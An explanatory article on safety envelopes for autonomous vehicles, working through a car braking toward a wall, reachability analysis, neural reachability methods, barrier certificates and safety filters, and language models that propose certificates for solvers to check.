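# Control-theoretic safety envelopes as specifications for autonomous vehicles

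## From "do not crash" to a set of safe states

A safety envelope is a set of vehicle states (combinations of variables such as position, speed and heading) from which the vehicle can still avoid a crash. Engineers derive the set from the vehicle's physics and express it in a form that an onboard computer can check while the vehicle moves. The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to control physical systems using feedback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists machines that engineers have protected with such mechanisms, including road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft and robot arms. It opens with the example of the F-16 fighter, which has an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

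A safety envelope turns the rule "do not crash" into a condition on a few numbers. Some AI researchers hope to do the same for "do not harm the user". Whether they can depends partly on how much of the vehicle envelope came from physics and how much from people agreeing on what counts as a failure. The simple example of a car driving toward a wall shows both.

### Specification, verification and validation

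A specification states exactly what a system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. One example is "the distance to the wall never falls below zero." "Drive safely" is too vague, because two honest inspectors could watch the same drive and disagree about whether it was safe.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification reflects what users need. Hobbs and colleagues phrase the two questions as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" A car can pass verification and fail validation. If the specification says only that the car must never touch a wall, a car that never leaves the garage meets it but doesn't take anyone anywhere.

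Nearly all the mathematics of safety envelopes is used for verification. A proof that a car will never leave a certain set of states is very valuable, but it is no evidence that the set is the right one.

Manufacturers use the word "specification" more broadly. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standards that makers of cars and machinery follow. In these standards, a safety specification is a set of documents covering what the system is for, which hazards its makers have identified and what they have done about each. A safety envelope is a small, mathematical part of that specification. The standards define harm as physical injury or damage to the health of persons, property or the environment, and risk as the severity of a harm combined with its probability. Manufacturers must show that they have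 reduced risk to an acceptable level, and they rely on standards and regulators to define "acceptable".

### A car heading for a wall

Suppose a car is driving at *v* metres per second straight towards a wall *d* metres away. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most *a* metres per second each second.

The **state** of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines how the modelled system will move. For this car the list is *d* and *v*. Distance alone is not enough, because what happens next to a car 60 m from the wall depends on whether it is moving at walking pace or motorway speed. More detailed models need longer lists. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small car on a race track with five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn.

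The **dynamics** are the rules by which the state changes. Here, *d* shrinks by *v* metres every second, and the pedals raise or lower *v*. The pedals are the control, and the problem is difficult only because that control is bounded. If the brakes could stop the car instantly, every position short of the wall would be safe at every speed.

The **constraint set** contains the states in which no violation is happening now. The car is in it while *d* is positive. (A car that comes to rest with its bumper exactly at the wall counts as stopped, not crashed.) This is what "do not hit the wall" literally means, but it is a poor guide to whether the car is in danger. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set.

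To find out whether the car is in trouble, work out how far it travels while stopping. Braking from *v* to rest at the full rate takes *v*/*a* seconds. The average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the car covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. It avoids the wall only if that distance fits into the distance it has:

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A **safe set** is a part of the constraint set in which the system can stay for all future time with the control it has. For the car, the states that satisfy the inequality form one. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with maximum braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 900/12 = 75 m to stop. If it is only 60 m from the wall at that speed, no failure is visible yet, but even with the brakes fully on from that instant, it hits the wall a little under three seconds later at about 13 m/s. To be safe at 60 m, it would have to be travelling slower than about 27 m/s.

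*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) works through the same example for a robot. It uses the term "inevitable collision states" for states in which the robot has not yet collided but can no longer avoid a collision. The backward reachable set is the general name for the states from which failure will follow whatever the controller does.

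### Why the car stays inside

The inequality came from a single stopping manoeuvre, but it can guarantee safety for all future time. One way to see why is to track the car's spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), which is the distance it has minus the distance it needs to stop. At 100 m and 30 m/s, the spare distance is 25 m.

Under full braking, *d* falls at *v* metres per second. The braking distance falls at the same rate, because it changes at *v*/*a* times the rate of change of speed, which is −*a*. The spare distance therefore stays constant until the car stops. It shrinks under gentler braking and shrinks faster under acceleration, so no permitted use of the pedals makes it grow while the car is moving forward.

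Two things follow. A car that begins with spare distance of zero or more, and brakes fully once the figure reaches zero, never leaves the set. A set with this property, that the system once inside never leaves it under a given controller, is an **invariant set**. And a car that begins with negative spare distance can never earn it back. At 60 m and 30 m/s the figure is −15 m, and it will be −15 m or worse when the speed reaches zero, which means that the car would come to rest 15 m beyond the face of the wall. (A function used in this way, with its sign marking the safe side and its rate of change showing that the system does not cross over, is the idea behind barrier certificates.)

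So if the car's state violates the inequality, no controller can keep it safe. The states that satisfy the inequality therefore form the largest safe set that any permitted control can achieve, which mathematicians call the **viability kernel**. Many engineers, including Derajić, call it the "maximal safe set".

### Safety belongs to the car and its controller together

The viability kernel describes what some controller could do. A particular car has a particular controller, and that controller may be worse.

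Suppose a car with the same brakes has an automatic driver that, for the passengers' comfort, never brakes harder than 4 m/s². It needs 112.5 m to stop from 30 m/s. If it is 80 m from the wall at that speed, it will crash at about 16 m/s, although full braking would have stopped it with 5 m to spare. If the driver never brakes at all, every state in which the car is moving towards the wall is unsafe, whatever the distance. The hardware is identical in all these cases, which is why Hobbs and colleagues insist that safety is a property of the system with its controller attached and is not defined without one.

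A controller can also be bad because it is too cautious. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that finding some safe set is usually easy. A robot in a static room is safe for ever if it starts at rest and never moves, but it does no useful work. Finding a set large enough for the machine to do its job is harder. The paper describes early self-driving prototypes that took the motorway exit because they could not establish that a merge was safe.

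### What physics supplies and what people supply

Physics supplies the curve. Once somebody has fixed the failure and the braking limit, *v*² = 2*ad* follows, and no committee can move it.

The designer decides what counts as a failure. Crash-test laboratories drive cars into walls on purpose, where the equations of motion are the same as on the road. Wang and colleagues write that the constraint set encodes what the designer wants. Their race-track car must stay on the track and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s, so parking violates the specification. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft in formation must never come within 30 m of each other. A separation of 29 m is a violation even though the aircraft have not collided, because people set the limit well short of a collision.

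The braking limit is only partly a fact of nature. Tyres and road surface determine how hard a particular car can brake on a particular day, but an engineer who has to fix *a* in advance is choosing a figure for cars, weather and drivers not yet encountered. Road designers face the same choice when they work out how far ahead a driver must be able to see. *Stopping Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's design guidance, recommends 11.2 feet per second squared (about 3.4 m/s²), because roughly 90% of drivers brake harder than this and a driver braking at this rate can keep control of the steering on a wet road. Both reasons are measurable facts about drivers and roads, but deciding that 90% is enough is a judgement.

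Such judgements also get revised. The US national highway design guide used to base braking distance on a friction factor and now bases it on a deceleration rate of 3.4 m/s², according to *Design*, the Federal Highway Administration's summary of changes to the guide.

These choices move the boundary a long way. For the car at 30 m/s:

| Assumption | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Full braking at 6 m/s², starting at once | 75 m |
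| The same, but the car must stop 5 m short of the wall | 80 m |
| Full braking at 6 m/s², after one second's delay | 105 m |
| Braking at 3.4 m/s², starting at once | 132 m |

A car 100 m from the wall is inside the envelope on the first two lines and outside it on the others. The most cautious line is not necessarily the best, because an automatic system built on 3.4 m/s² would take over braking from the driver at 130 m, when most drivers could still stop with plenty of room.

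The model also omits steering, so "can no longer avoid the wall" means "can no longer avoid it by braking", and a real driver at 60 m might still swerve. It omits ice too. If the road allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car needs 450 m to stop, and a guarantee computed for 6 m/s² is void. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees derived from any model no longer hold where the real system departs significantly from it. Hsu and colleagues answer the common complaint that safety proofs promise the impossible by pointing to the proofs' conditions. A proof establishes that a given system will not suffer a specified class of failure under operating conditions that someone must also state. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

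The wall is an easy case because it stands still and its position is known. A correct proof that the car will never hit the wall does not rule out hitting a cyclist. Hess and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete specification in advance for open environments such as public roads, with their unexpected pedestrians and erratic drivers.

### Where the failure definition comes from

People had to define failure for vehicles before the mathematics could start, and they seem to have found this easy. *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a paper on controllers that must avoid failure for all time, says failure is "often straightforward to define" but hard to cope with. Hardly anyone disputes that a car that has hit a wall has failed, and the crash shows up in two numbers that the car can measure.

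It is much less clear that this approach carries over to AI systems. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) want to bring control-theoretic methods to AI, and in *Human-AI Safety* they agree that specifying failure is the first step in any safety framework. They also recognize that failure is harder to specify for AI. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, whereas a chatbot that has produced a racist slight may be unable to detect its effect on the reader. The industrial definition of harm, which refers to physical injury and property damage, would not obviously cover that effect.

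Vehicle engineers arrived at a definition of failure that was both measurable and widely accepted. Whether AI developers can do the same for the harms their systems cause depends partly on how the engineers did it. If the definition came mainly from physics, AI developers may have no substitute, because no equation of motion links a chatbot's next sentence to a reader's distress. If it came mainly from agreement, AI developers would need to reach a similar agreement, and people have at least some practice in agreeing on what counts as dangerous, down to the figure of 3.4 m/s².

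## Reachable sets and the point where a crash becomes unavoidable

The envelope for the car and the wall took one line of algebra because the best manoeuvre was clearly to brake as hard as possible. For most vehicles, the best manoeuvre is not obvious. A pilot with another aircraft ahead can turn left or right, early or late, and the best choice depends on what the other aircraft does next. Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, handles such cases by computing which states lead to failure, without anyone having to guess the escape manoeuvre first.

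### Forward and backward

A **forward reachable set** contains every state that a system can reach from a given start within a given time. If it contains no failure states, the start is safe for that long. If it does contain one, the system could fail, but a competent controller might still prevent it.

The **backward reachable set** contains the states from which failure is unavoidable. The calculation starts from the failure states and steps back in time, so a single run covers all possible starting states.

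The set has to include states that lead to failure at any moment in the period, not just at its end. Otherwise, a car that passed through a wall and was clear of it by the end of the period would count as safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls this larger set a "tube". *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005), whose method much later work builds on, calls it the backward reachable set.

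### Giving every state a number

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability represents failure with a number instead of a yes or no. The designer first picks a **failure margin**, *l*(*x*), which is positive when the state *x* is not a failure and zero or negative when it is. For two airliners, it could be the distance between them minus the five nautical miles that US rules require.

If the smallest margin over a whole flight from some starting state is zero or below, the flight included a failure. This smallest margin depends on both the pilot and the surroundings, so the method treats them as opponents in a game. The controller maximizes the smallest margin, and a **disturbance**, which may stand for wind, modelling error or another pilot, minimizes it within stated bounds. The **value** of the starting state, *V*, is the smallest margin that results when both sides play optimally.

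Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance react to the controller's current input. Real wind does not react to the pilot, but the guarantee must hold for every wind within the bounds, including the one that turns out to be worst for whatever the pilot does.

Trying out every possible flight would take for ever. Fortunately the values of neighbouring states are linked by an equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

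min{ ∂*V*/∂*t* + *H*, *l*(*x*) − *V* } = 0, where *H* = max over *u* of min over *d* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)

Here *u* is the control, *d* the disturbance and *f* the rate at which the state changes. ∇*V* is the slope of *V* across the states, so *H* is the rate at which the vehicle's motion changes the value when both sides make their best choice. At every state and time, the smaller of the two terms in the braces must be zero. If the worst moment of the flight is now, the value equals the present margin and the second term is zero. If the worst moment is still to come, the first term is zero, so the value stays constant while both sides keep making their best choices. At the end of the period, no later moment can be worse, so *V* equals *l*, and a computer can start there and calculate *V* backwards in time.

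States with *V* ≤ 0 form the backward reachable set, and from states with *V* > 0 the controller can avoid failure for the whole period. For the car and the wall, *V* is the spare distance. If the computation continues backward in time until the set stops growing, the states left outside form the viability kernel. The calculation also gives the escape manoeuvre, which is the *u* that achieves the maximum in *H*. The vehicle must apply this *u* on the boundary of the safe set and may apply any available control elsewhere in the set.

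### A pursuit game in three variables

Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on a classic problem, the game of two identical cars. Each car moves in a plane at a fixed speed and steers by choosing its turn rate, up to a limit. One car, the pursuer, tries to get within a distance *β* of the other, the evader.

Two positions and two headings make six numbers. But a collision depends only on where the vehicles are relative to each other, and moving both of them ten miles north changes nothing. So put the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis. The pursuer is then *x*₁ ahead and *x*₂ to the left, and its heading differs from the evader's by *x*₃. These three numbers are enough:

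d*x*₁/d*t* = −*v*ₑ + *v*ₚ cos *x*₃ + *ω*ₑ*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *v*ₚ sin *x*₃ − *ω*ₑ*x*₁

d*x*₃/d*t* = *ω*ₚ − *ω*ₑ

The speeds are *v*ₑ and *v*ₚ, and the turn rates are *ω*ₑ (the control) and *ω*ₚ (the disturbance). The terms *ω*ₑ*x*₂ and *ω*ₑ*x*₁ appear because the axes rotate with the evader. The failure margin is √(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) − *β*.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) used a small version of this game, with both speeds at 0.75 m/s, turn rates of up to 3 radians per second and *β* = 0.25 m. Suppose the pursuer is 0.3 m directly behind the evader and heading the same way. The state is safe, with a margin of only 0.05 m, because the evader can drive straight on and a pursuer of equal speed will never close the gap.

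If the pursuer is 0.7 m directly ahead of the evader and facing it, the evader can no longer avoid a collision, even though the margin is 0.45 m. The pursuer can mirror any turn the evader makes, so neither gets past the other sideways. Even in its tightest turn, the evader moves 0.25 m forward before it faces sideways. The pursuer moves 0.25 m toward it in the same time, and the gap shrinks to 0.2 m, which is close enough to collide. The same asymmetry appears with one set of aircraft parameters, for which Mitchell and colleagues describe an unsafe region that extends many miles in front of an aircraft but not far behind.

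This game has an exact solution, so the computed answer can be checked against it. At about 240,000 points on the true boundary, Mitchell and colleagues found an average error below 3% of a grid cell and a maximum of about one cell. The computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one, so a strict guarantee would need a small buffer. They also tested the method on about 1,600 examples from the air traffic control centre for northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which suggests that three variables describe high-altitude cruising well enough.

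### The cost of a grid

The standard method stores *V* at the points of a grid. With 100 points per axis, a grid over two variables has 10,000 points, one over three has a million, and one over six has a trillion. At eight bytes a point, the six-variable grid takes up eight terabytes for a single moment. Relative coordinates reduced the pursuit game from six variables to three, which made its grid a million times smaller.

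In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could examine systems of up to three variables interactively, while systems of four or five were slow but feasible. Fifteen years later, Bansal and Tomlin still put the practical limit at five. They report that attempts at seven variables used very coarse grids and quickly accumulated errors.

Engineers can sometimes split a large problem into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe an exact way to do this when a system's equations separate into groups, even if the groups share some variables or controls. Six variables that separate into two groups of three need two million cells instead of a trillion. Researchers have applied the technique to six- and ten-variable models of quadrotors (four-rotor drones). Where the equations do not separate, an engineer can cut a link between them by treating the missing variable as a disturbance. If done carefully,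 this makes the computed unsafe set too large but never too small, so the safety guarantee still holds, but the vehicle has less usable space.

Carelessly splitting a reachability problem into smaller ones classifies some unsafe states as safe. Bansal and Tomlin studied a game with two evaders and one pursuer, which has nine variables. The usual shortcut was to solve the game for each pair of vehicles and combine the unsafe sets. This misses states in which each evader could escape the pursuer on its own, but the pursuer can force the two evaders to collide.

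### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach, a method developed by Bansal and Tomlin, solves the nine-variable game as a single problem. Instead of a grid, it uses a neural network that estimates *V* from a state and a time. Bansal and Tomlin had no solved examples to train on, so they used the equation itself to train the network. Each training step draws about 65,000 random states, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at those states, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. Training took 16 hours for the three-variable pursuit game and 17 hours for the same game in all six variables, with similar accuracy.

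The guarantee no longer holds, because a trained network never satisfies the equation exactly and DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally. Where the estimate of *V* is too high, the network may label an unsafe state safe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that in the six-variable game DeepReach's estimate was too high at about half of all states, and that it labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states safe.

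To fix this, they train the network to solve a slightly pessimistic version of the equation, shifted by a margin *ε*. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation never labels an unsafe state safe, and that it understates the true value by at most *ε* times the remaining time. The proof does not cover the network, which only approximates that solution, but the network labelled just 0.06% of the unsafe states safe. On systems of up to 13 variables, it violated the required inequalities at 1–3% of sampled states, compared with 25–52% for DeepReach.

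Small error rates of this kind can hide a good many crashes. Givens and colleagues started the six-variable game from states that the exact solution certifies as safe, so a perfect safety filter would have prevented every collision. Against an adversary trained to cause collisions, the evader crashed in 16% of runs with no filter, 9.8% with DeepReach and 7.8% with ConDR. (In the three-variable game ConDR's figure was 0.4%.)

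A full proof is still possible, but so far only for much smaller problems. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, use automated reasoning software to prove that the network's violation of the equation stays below a bound at every state in a region, not only at sampled ones. Their example has two variables and a network of 16 neurons. Proving the tightest bound took 5,537 seconds (about an hour and a half), although the problem is small enough to fit on a 10,000-cell grid.

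For larger systems, researchers offer statistical guarantees. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) handle systems of up to 80 variables, with a false-positive rate of about 2.1%. The 80-variable system is an artificial network of linked components whose equations separate, so the result can be compared with a true answer. Their 13-variable quadrotor, which has to fly through a gate, is closer to a real vehicle. For the quadrotor, they certify a region in which at most 1% of states lead to a violation, with a one-in-ten-billion chance that the certificate is wrong. The region covers only 3.65% of the state space, mostly because a violation is usually already unavoidable from a randomly drawn state. Neither of the two other methods they tested produced a region that met the standard.

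A 1% violation rate is a much weaker guarantee than no violations, and it is an average over randomly drawn states, but a real vehicle does not visit states at random. A filter that intervenes as late as possible lets the vehicle run right up to the boundary, where a small error in *V* can change whether a state is classified as safe. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared learned boundaries directly with true ones, including on a 40-variable network, and found errors that measures of total volume can miss. The paper also proves that its scheme converges to the true value as the steps in time and space shrink, but this proof too applies to the exact scheme and not the trained network.

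### How much of the boundary comes from physics

Someone has to choose the disturbance bound that all these methods use as an input. For example, suppose a drone is flying towards a building at 10 m/s and its rotors can slow it by at most 5 m/s². If the wind can accelerate it towards the building by up to *w*, its net deceleration could be as low as 5 − *w*, and it could need 100/(2(5 − *w*)) metres to stop.

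| Strongest push assumed, *w* (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m |
| 1 | 12.5 m |
| 2.5 | 20 m |
| 4 | 50 m |
| 5 | cannot stop |

The drone and the building are the same in every row. If the wind can accelerate the drone by more than 5 m/s², the safe set is empty, because a sustained wind would eventually push even a hovering drone into the wall. The safe set is also empty in the pursuit game if the pursuer is faster than the evader and can turn at least as tightly, because the pursuer can get onto the evader's track and follow it until it catches up.

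The analysis therefore has to assume some bound low enough that the vehicle can still operate. The form of the assumption also matters, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that their treatment may be too pessimistic about quantities that are unknown but constant. For example, if the exact weight of a drone's cargo is unknown, the mathematics allows that weight to change from one instant to the next.

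Feng and colleagues had to choose a disturbance bound for a radio-controlled car. Their network estimates safety from an overhead image of the track, about 16,000 pixels, together with a few measurements of the car's motion and a disturbance setting between 0 and 0.3. They used 0.1 in simulated racing and raised it to 0.2 for the real car to allow for a delay of about 50 milliseconds and other mismatches with the simulation. The car completed ten laps without a collision, whereas without the filter it had three collisions in its first lap. This is good evidence that 0.2 was enough for this car on this track, at speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. As with the car's braking limit, someone has to choose the bound before the equation can determine the boundary.

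### When the real vehicle departs from the model

Suppose the drone's designer assumed *w* = 1 m/s². The filter lets the drone approach at 10 m/s until it is 12.5 m from the building, then brakes fully. If the wind actually pushes at 2.5 m/s², the drone hits the wall at about 6 m/s. As with the car on ice, the guarantee no longer holds, and the designer could not have detected this from *V*.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that include the uncertainty explicitly, so that the guarantee covers a range of possible vehicles instead of one. ConDR's margin *ε* gives this kind of protection. Givens and colleagues tested how much model error it tolerates by making the pursuer faster and the evader slower by the same fraction, while the filter kept using the old speeds. Collision rates held steady until the fraction roughly equalled *ε*, and then rose. With *ε* = 0, the filter failed almost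 as quickly as DeepReach. Larger margins tolerated larger errors, but the mismatch between the learned set and the true one grew roughly in proportion to *ε*.

A vehicle can also check its model while moving. Bansal and colleagues describe a quadrotor that updated its safety analysis from flight data and became more cautious when the data no longer matched the model's predictions. Although its model crudely treated the whole aircraft as a single point, the quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error without crashing, and it backed away when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance.

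## Barrier certificates and proving a set safe with one function

Reachability analysis calculates the exact edge of the safe set, but on a grid it becomes impractical beyond about five variables. A proof of safety often doesn't need the exact edge. To show that a car will not hit a wall, it is enough to find a line that separates the car's starting states from the crash states and that the car never crosses. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) turned this idea into a method. A **barrier certificate** is a function that defines such a line. Checking one requires knowing which way the system moves on the line, but not computing its trajectories.

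### The three conditions

Let *f*(*x*, *w*) be the rate at which the state *x* changes under a disturbance *w*, with the controller already built in. A function *B* is a barrier certificate if:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- *B*(*x*) > 0 at every unsafe state
- wherever *B*(*x*) = 0, ∇*B* · *f*(*x*, *w*) ≤ 0 for every disturbance within the stated bounds

∇*B* · *f* is the rate at which *B* changes as the system moves. *B* starts at or below zero and would have to rise through zero before the system could reach an unsafe state. The condition on the line *B* = 0 prevents that rise.

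For a car moving at speed *v* toward a wall at distance *d*, with full-braking deceleration *a*, the function *B* = *v*² − 2*ad* is a barrier certificate. If *a* = 6 m/s² and the car starts 100 m from the wall at 30 m/s, *B* = −300. Beyond the wall *d* is negative, so *B* is positive. *B* stays constant under full braking, so it remains negative and the car never passes the wall.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the condition on the line to Nagumo. He showed in the 1940s that a system stays in the set *h* ≥ 0, where *h* = −*B* and positive values are safe, exactly when *h* is not decreasing at any point of the boundary. The theorem also requires the slope of *h* to be nonzero on the boundary. Suppose a car rolls towards the wall at constant speed and *h* = *d*³. Then *h* changes at the rate −3*d*²*v*, which is zero at the wall, so the boundary condition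 holds but the car still drives into the wall. The 2004 theorem omits the slope requirement, but requiring *B* to be strictly decreasing on the line rules out such cases.

A certificate covers all future time, which a forward simulation cannot always do. In one of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples, the starting region contains a point where the system can rest, and trajectories starting very close to it take arbitrarily long to move away. No simulation of finite length can show where they all end up. Prajna and Jadbabaie used a polynomial of degree four to prove that none of them reaches the unsafe region, even with one system parameter uncertain by 10% either way.

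Prajna and Rantzer (2005) prove in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* that every safe continuous system has a certificate under some technical conditions, which exclude regions where the system can come to rest. If a search finds no certificate for a safe system that meets these conditions, the search was too narrow. They illustrate the idea with a toy system that has four states and arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. State 1 is the start and state 4 is unsafe. A certificate would give each state a number that never rises along an arrow but is higher at 4 than at 1. No such numbers exist, because the arrows lead from 1 to 4. If the arrow between 2 and 4 pointed the other way, state 4 would be unreachable, and the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 1 would work.

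### Correcting a driver's commands

A barrier certificate applies to a controller that is already designed. When commands come from a driver or unverified software, a **control barrier function** determines which ones are allowed at each moment.

For the car, we can use *h* = 2*ad* − *v*², which is the spare distance multiplied by 2*a*. Hobbs and colleagues use the same function with *a* = 1. If the pedals produce an acceleration *u*, negative for braking, then *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(*a* + *u*).

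An early definition required that *h* never decrease anywhere in the safe set. For the car, this would mean braking fully even a kilometre from the wall. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a looser condition:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive constant, although their definition allows other increasing functions of *h*. Far from the boundary *h* may fall quickly. On the boundary it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. To qualify as a control barrier function, *h* must leave at least one available command that satisfies the inequality at every state in the set. For the car, the inequality becomes:

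*u* ≤ −*a* + *αh*/(2*v*)

With *a* = 6 m/s², *v* = 30 m/s and *α* = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to wall | *h* | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1,500 | +6.5 m/s² (in practice, no restriction) |
| 135 m | 720 | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 100 m | 300 | −3.5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The limit never drops below −*a* while *h* is zero or more, so the brakes can always comply.

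A safety filter then chooses the allowed command closest to the driver's. It minimizes (*u* − *u*ᵈʳⁱᵛᵉʳ)² subject to the limit. This is a **quadratic program** because the quantity to minimize is a square and the constraint is linear in the command. When braking is the only command, a filter at 100 m leaves braking of 4 m/s² unchanged and raises braking of 2 m/s² to 3.5 m/s². When the filter controls both steering and brakes, the program finds the smallest combined correction to the two. Computers can solve such problems fast enough to control moving machines. Ames and colleagues cite quadratic-program controllers that ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

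The designer chooses *α*, which determines how early the filter intervenes. At a steady 30 m/s, it first intervenes 75 + 30/*α* metres from the wall, which is 90 m for *α* = 2, 135 m for *α* = 0.5 and 375 m for *α* = 0.1. All three values prevent the crash, so the designer has to decide how early an intervention drivers will tolerate.

In their 2019 overview, Ames and colleagues point out that the inequality also helps the system recover if noise pushes it slightly outside the set. There *h* is negative, and the inequality forces it to rise, which brings the system back. This works only if the machine can apply the extra control needed. For the car, a negative *h* would require braking harder than *a*, which is impossible, so the designer has to leave a buffer.

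### Why distance alone fails

The obvious barrier for a wall is the distance to it, *h* = *d*. Its rate of change is −*v*, which does not contain *u*. The condition becomes *v* ≤ *αd*, so the pedal position at any given instant has no effect on whether it holds. With *α* = 0.5 and a speed of 30 m/s, the condition holds until the car is 60 m from the wall, and the filter would allow full throttle up to that point. Any closer, no command satisfies the condition, and the car, which needs 75 m to stop, can no longer avoid the wall.

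Control theorists say that *d* has **relative degree** two, meaning that it must be differentiated twice before the control appears. The usual remedy is to use *αd* − *v* as a new barrier, because its rate of change contains *u*. The filter can then act, but it may require more braking than the car can produce. On the new boundary the car must brake at *αv*, which is 15 m/s² at 30 m/s with *α* = 0.5. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) shows that if speed has no upper limit, this barrier is valid only for *α* = 0, which forbids any movement towards the wall. A speed limit makes the barrier usable. With a limit of 30 m/s and *α* = 0.2, the required braking never exceeds 6 m/s², but at top speed the car must stay at least 150 m from the wall, twice the distance it needs to stop.

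Even *h* = 2*ad* − *v*² allows any command when the car is stationary, because *u* drops out of its rate of change. In continuous time this is harmless, because the limit returns as soon as the car moves, but a real filter recalculates at intervals. If a car is parked 1 cm from the wall and the filter updates every tenth of a second, a driver who accelerates at 3 m/s² will cover 1.5 cm before the next update. In *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) found that designers often overlook this problem, and that it can let large, unsafe commands through or make the control switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary. Their remedy, which they tested on a quadrotor, combines several barrier functions and limits the time between updates.

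### How engineers find certificates

For the car, the stopping-distance formula supplies *h*. Most systems have no such formula, so engineers search for a function by computer.

**Sum-of-squares programming** searches for a barrier certificate among polynomials. Proving that a polynomial is never negative is hard in general, but it is easy once the polynomial is written as a sum of squares, as in *x*² − 2*x* + 2 = (*x* − 1)² + 1. The designer picks a degree and rewrites each barrier condition as a requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares. An optimization program then searches for suitable coefficients. A polynomial of degree four in six variables has 210 coefficients, compared with a trillion points for a six-variable grid. However, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation required grows quickly with the number of variables and that the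 method mostly works with polynomials of low degree.

The search can also fail to prove that a safe system is safe. Prajna and Jadbabaie wanted to prove that one variable in a switching control system never exceeds 5 in magnitude when disturbances are no larger than 1. Their first search used a simplified condition, that *B* never increases anywhere, and could prove safety only for disturbances up to 0.005. They then dropped the simplification and alternated between improving *B* and improving the auxiliary polynomials in the proof, which raised the limit for the same system to 0.625 and then to 1.

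Neural networks can represent many more shapes than low-degree polynomials, but training doesn't prove that a network meets the barrier conditions. Tools such as FOSSIL (2021) therefore pair the network with an **SMT solver**, a program that either proves that no state violates a condition or produces a state that does. The tool adds each counterexample to the training data and trains the network again. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the network is a valid barrier certificate, regardless of how it was trained.

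### Language models as certificate writers

The same division of labour suits language models, which can propose a formula and leave the proof to a solver. Taheri and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 systems with one to eight variables. In 68 of them, the model must design a controller as well as a certificate. Their framework retrieves a similar solved problem and prompts the language model for a candidate. It then tests the candidate at 5,000 sampled states and, if it passes, sends it to an SMT solver. If a candidate fails, the framework returns the violated conditions to the model for another attempt, with up to five rounds and up to four refinements in each.

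Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems from a single prompt and 90 with the full framework. ChatGPT-4o went from 17 to 46. Claude found 49 of its 90 solutions on the first attempt, with the help of the retrieved examples. The ten failures involved complicated mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. On some of these the model found no valid function, and on others the solver ran out of time.

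Many of the solutions are simple. For one four-variable system, the model proposed a sphere of radius 5 around the point where the system comes to rest, with the starting states well inside it and the unsafe states well outside. Some of the gain over a single prompt comes from the store of solved problems, so the gain may be smaller on systems unlike any in the store. The framework also sometimes replaces functions that a solver cannot handle with approximations, and the proof then covers only the approximation unless someone bounds the error. Both language models are now old, and newer ones would probably solve more.

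Later work changes both how certificates are found and how they are checked. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to write certificates as formulas, so nobody has to choose a template in advance. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to synthesize certificates and checks them with SMT solvers and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

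### Many published barriers are only candidates

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that much of the research on control barrier functions assumes what it is meant to prove. By the theorem, the system stays safe if *h* is a control barrier function. To use it, an author must show that at every state in the claimed set, some command within the machine's real limits satisfies the inequality. Without this step, *h* is only a candidate, and the guarantee is only that the system is safe if something can keep it safe. Kim's deliberately absurd example is a vehicle touching a wall while moving into it at the speed of light. The vehicle satisfies "distance is not negative", so it would count as safe under a theorem that assumes a safe controller exists.

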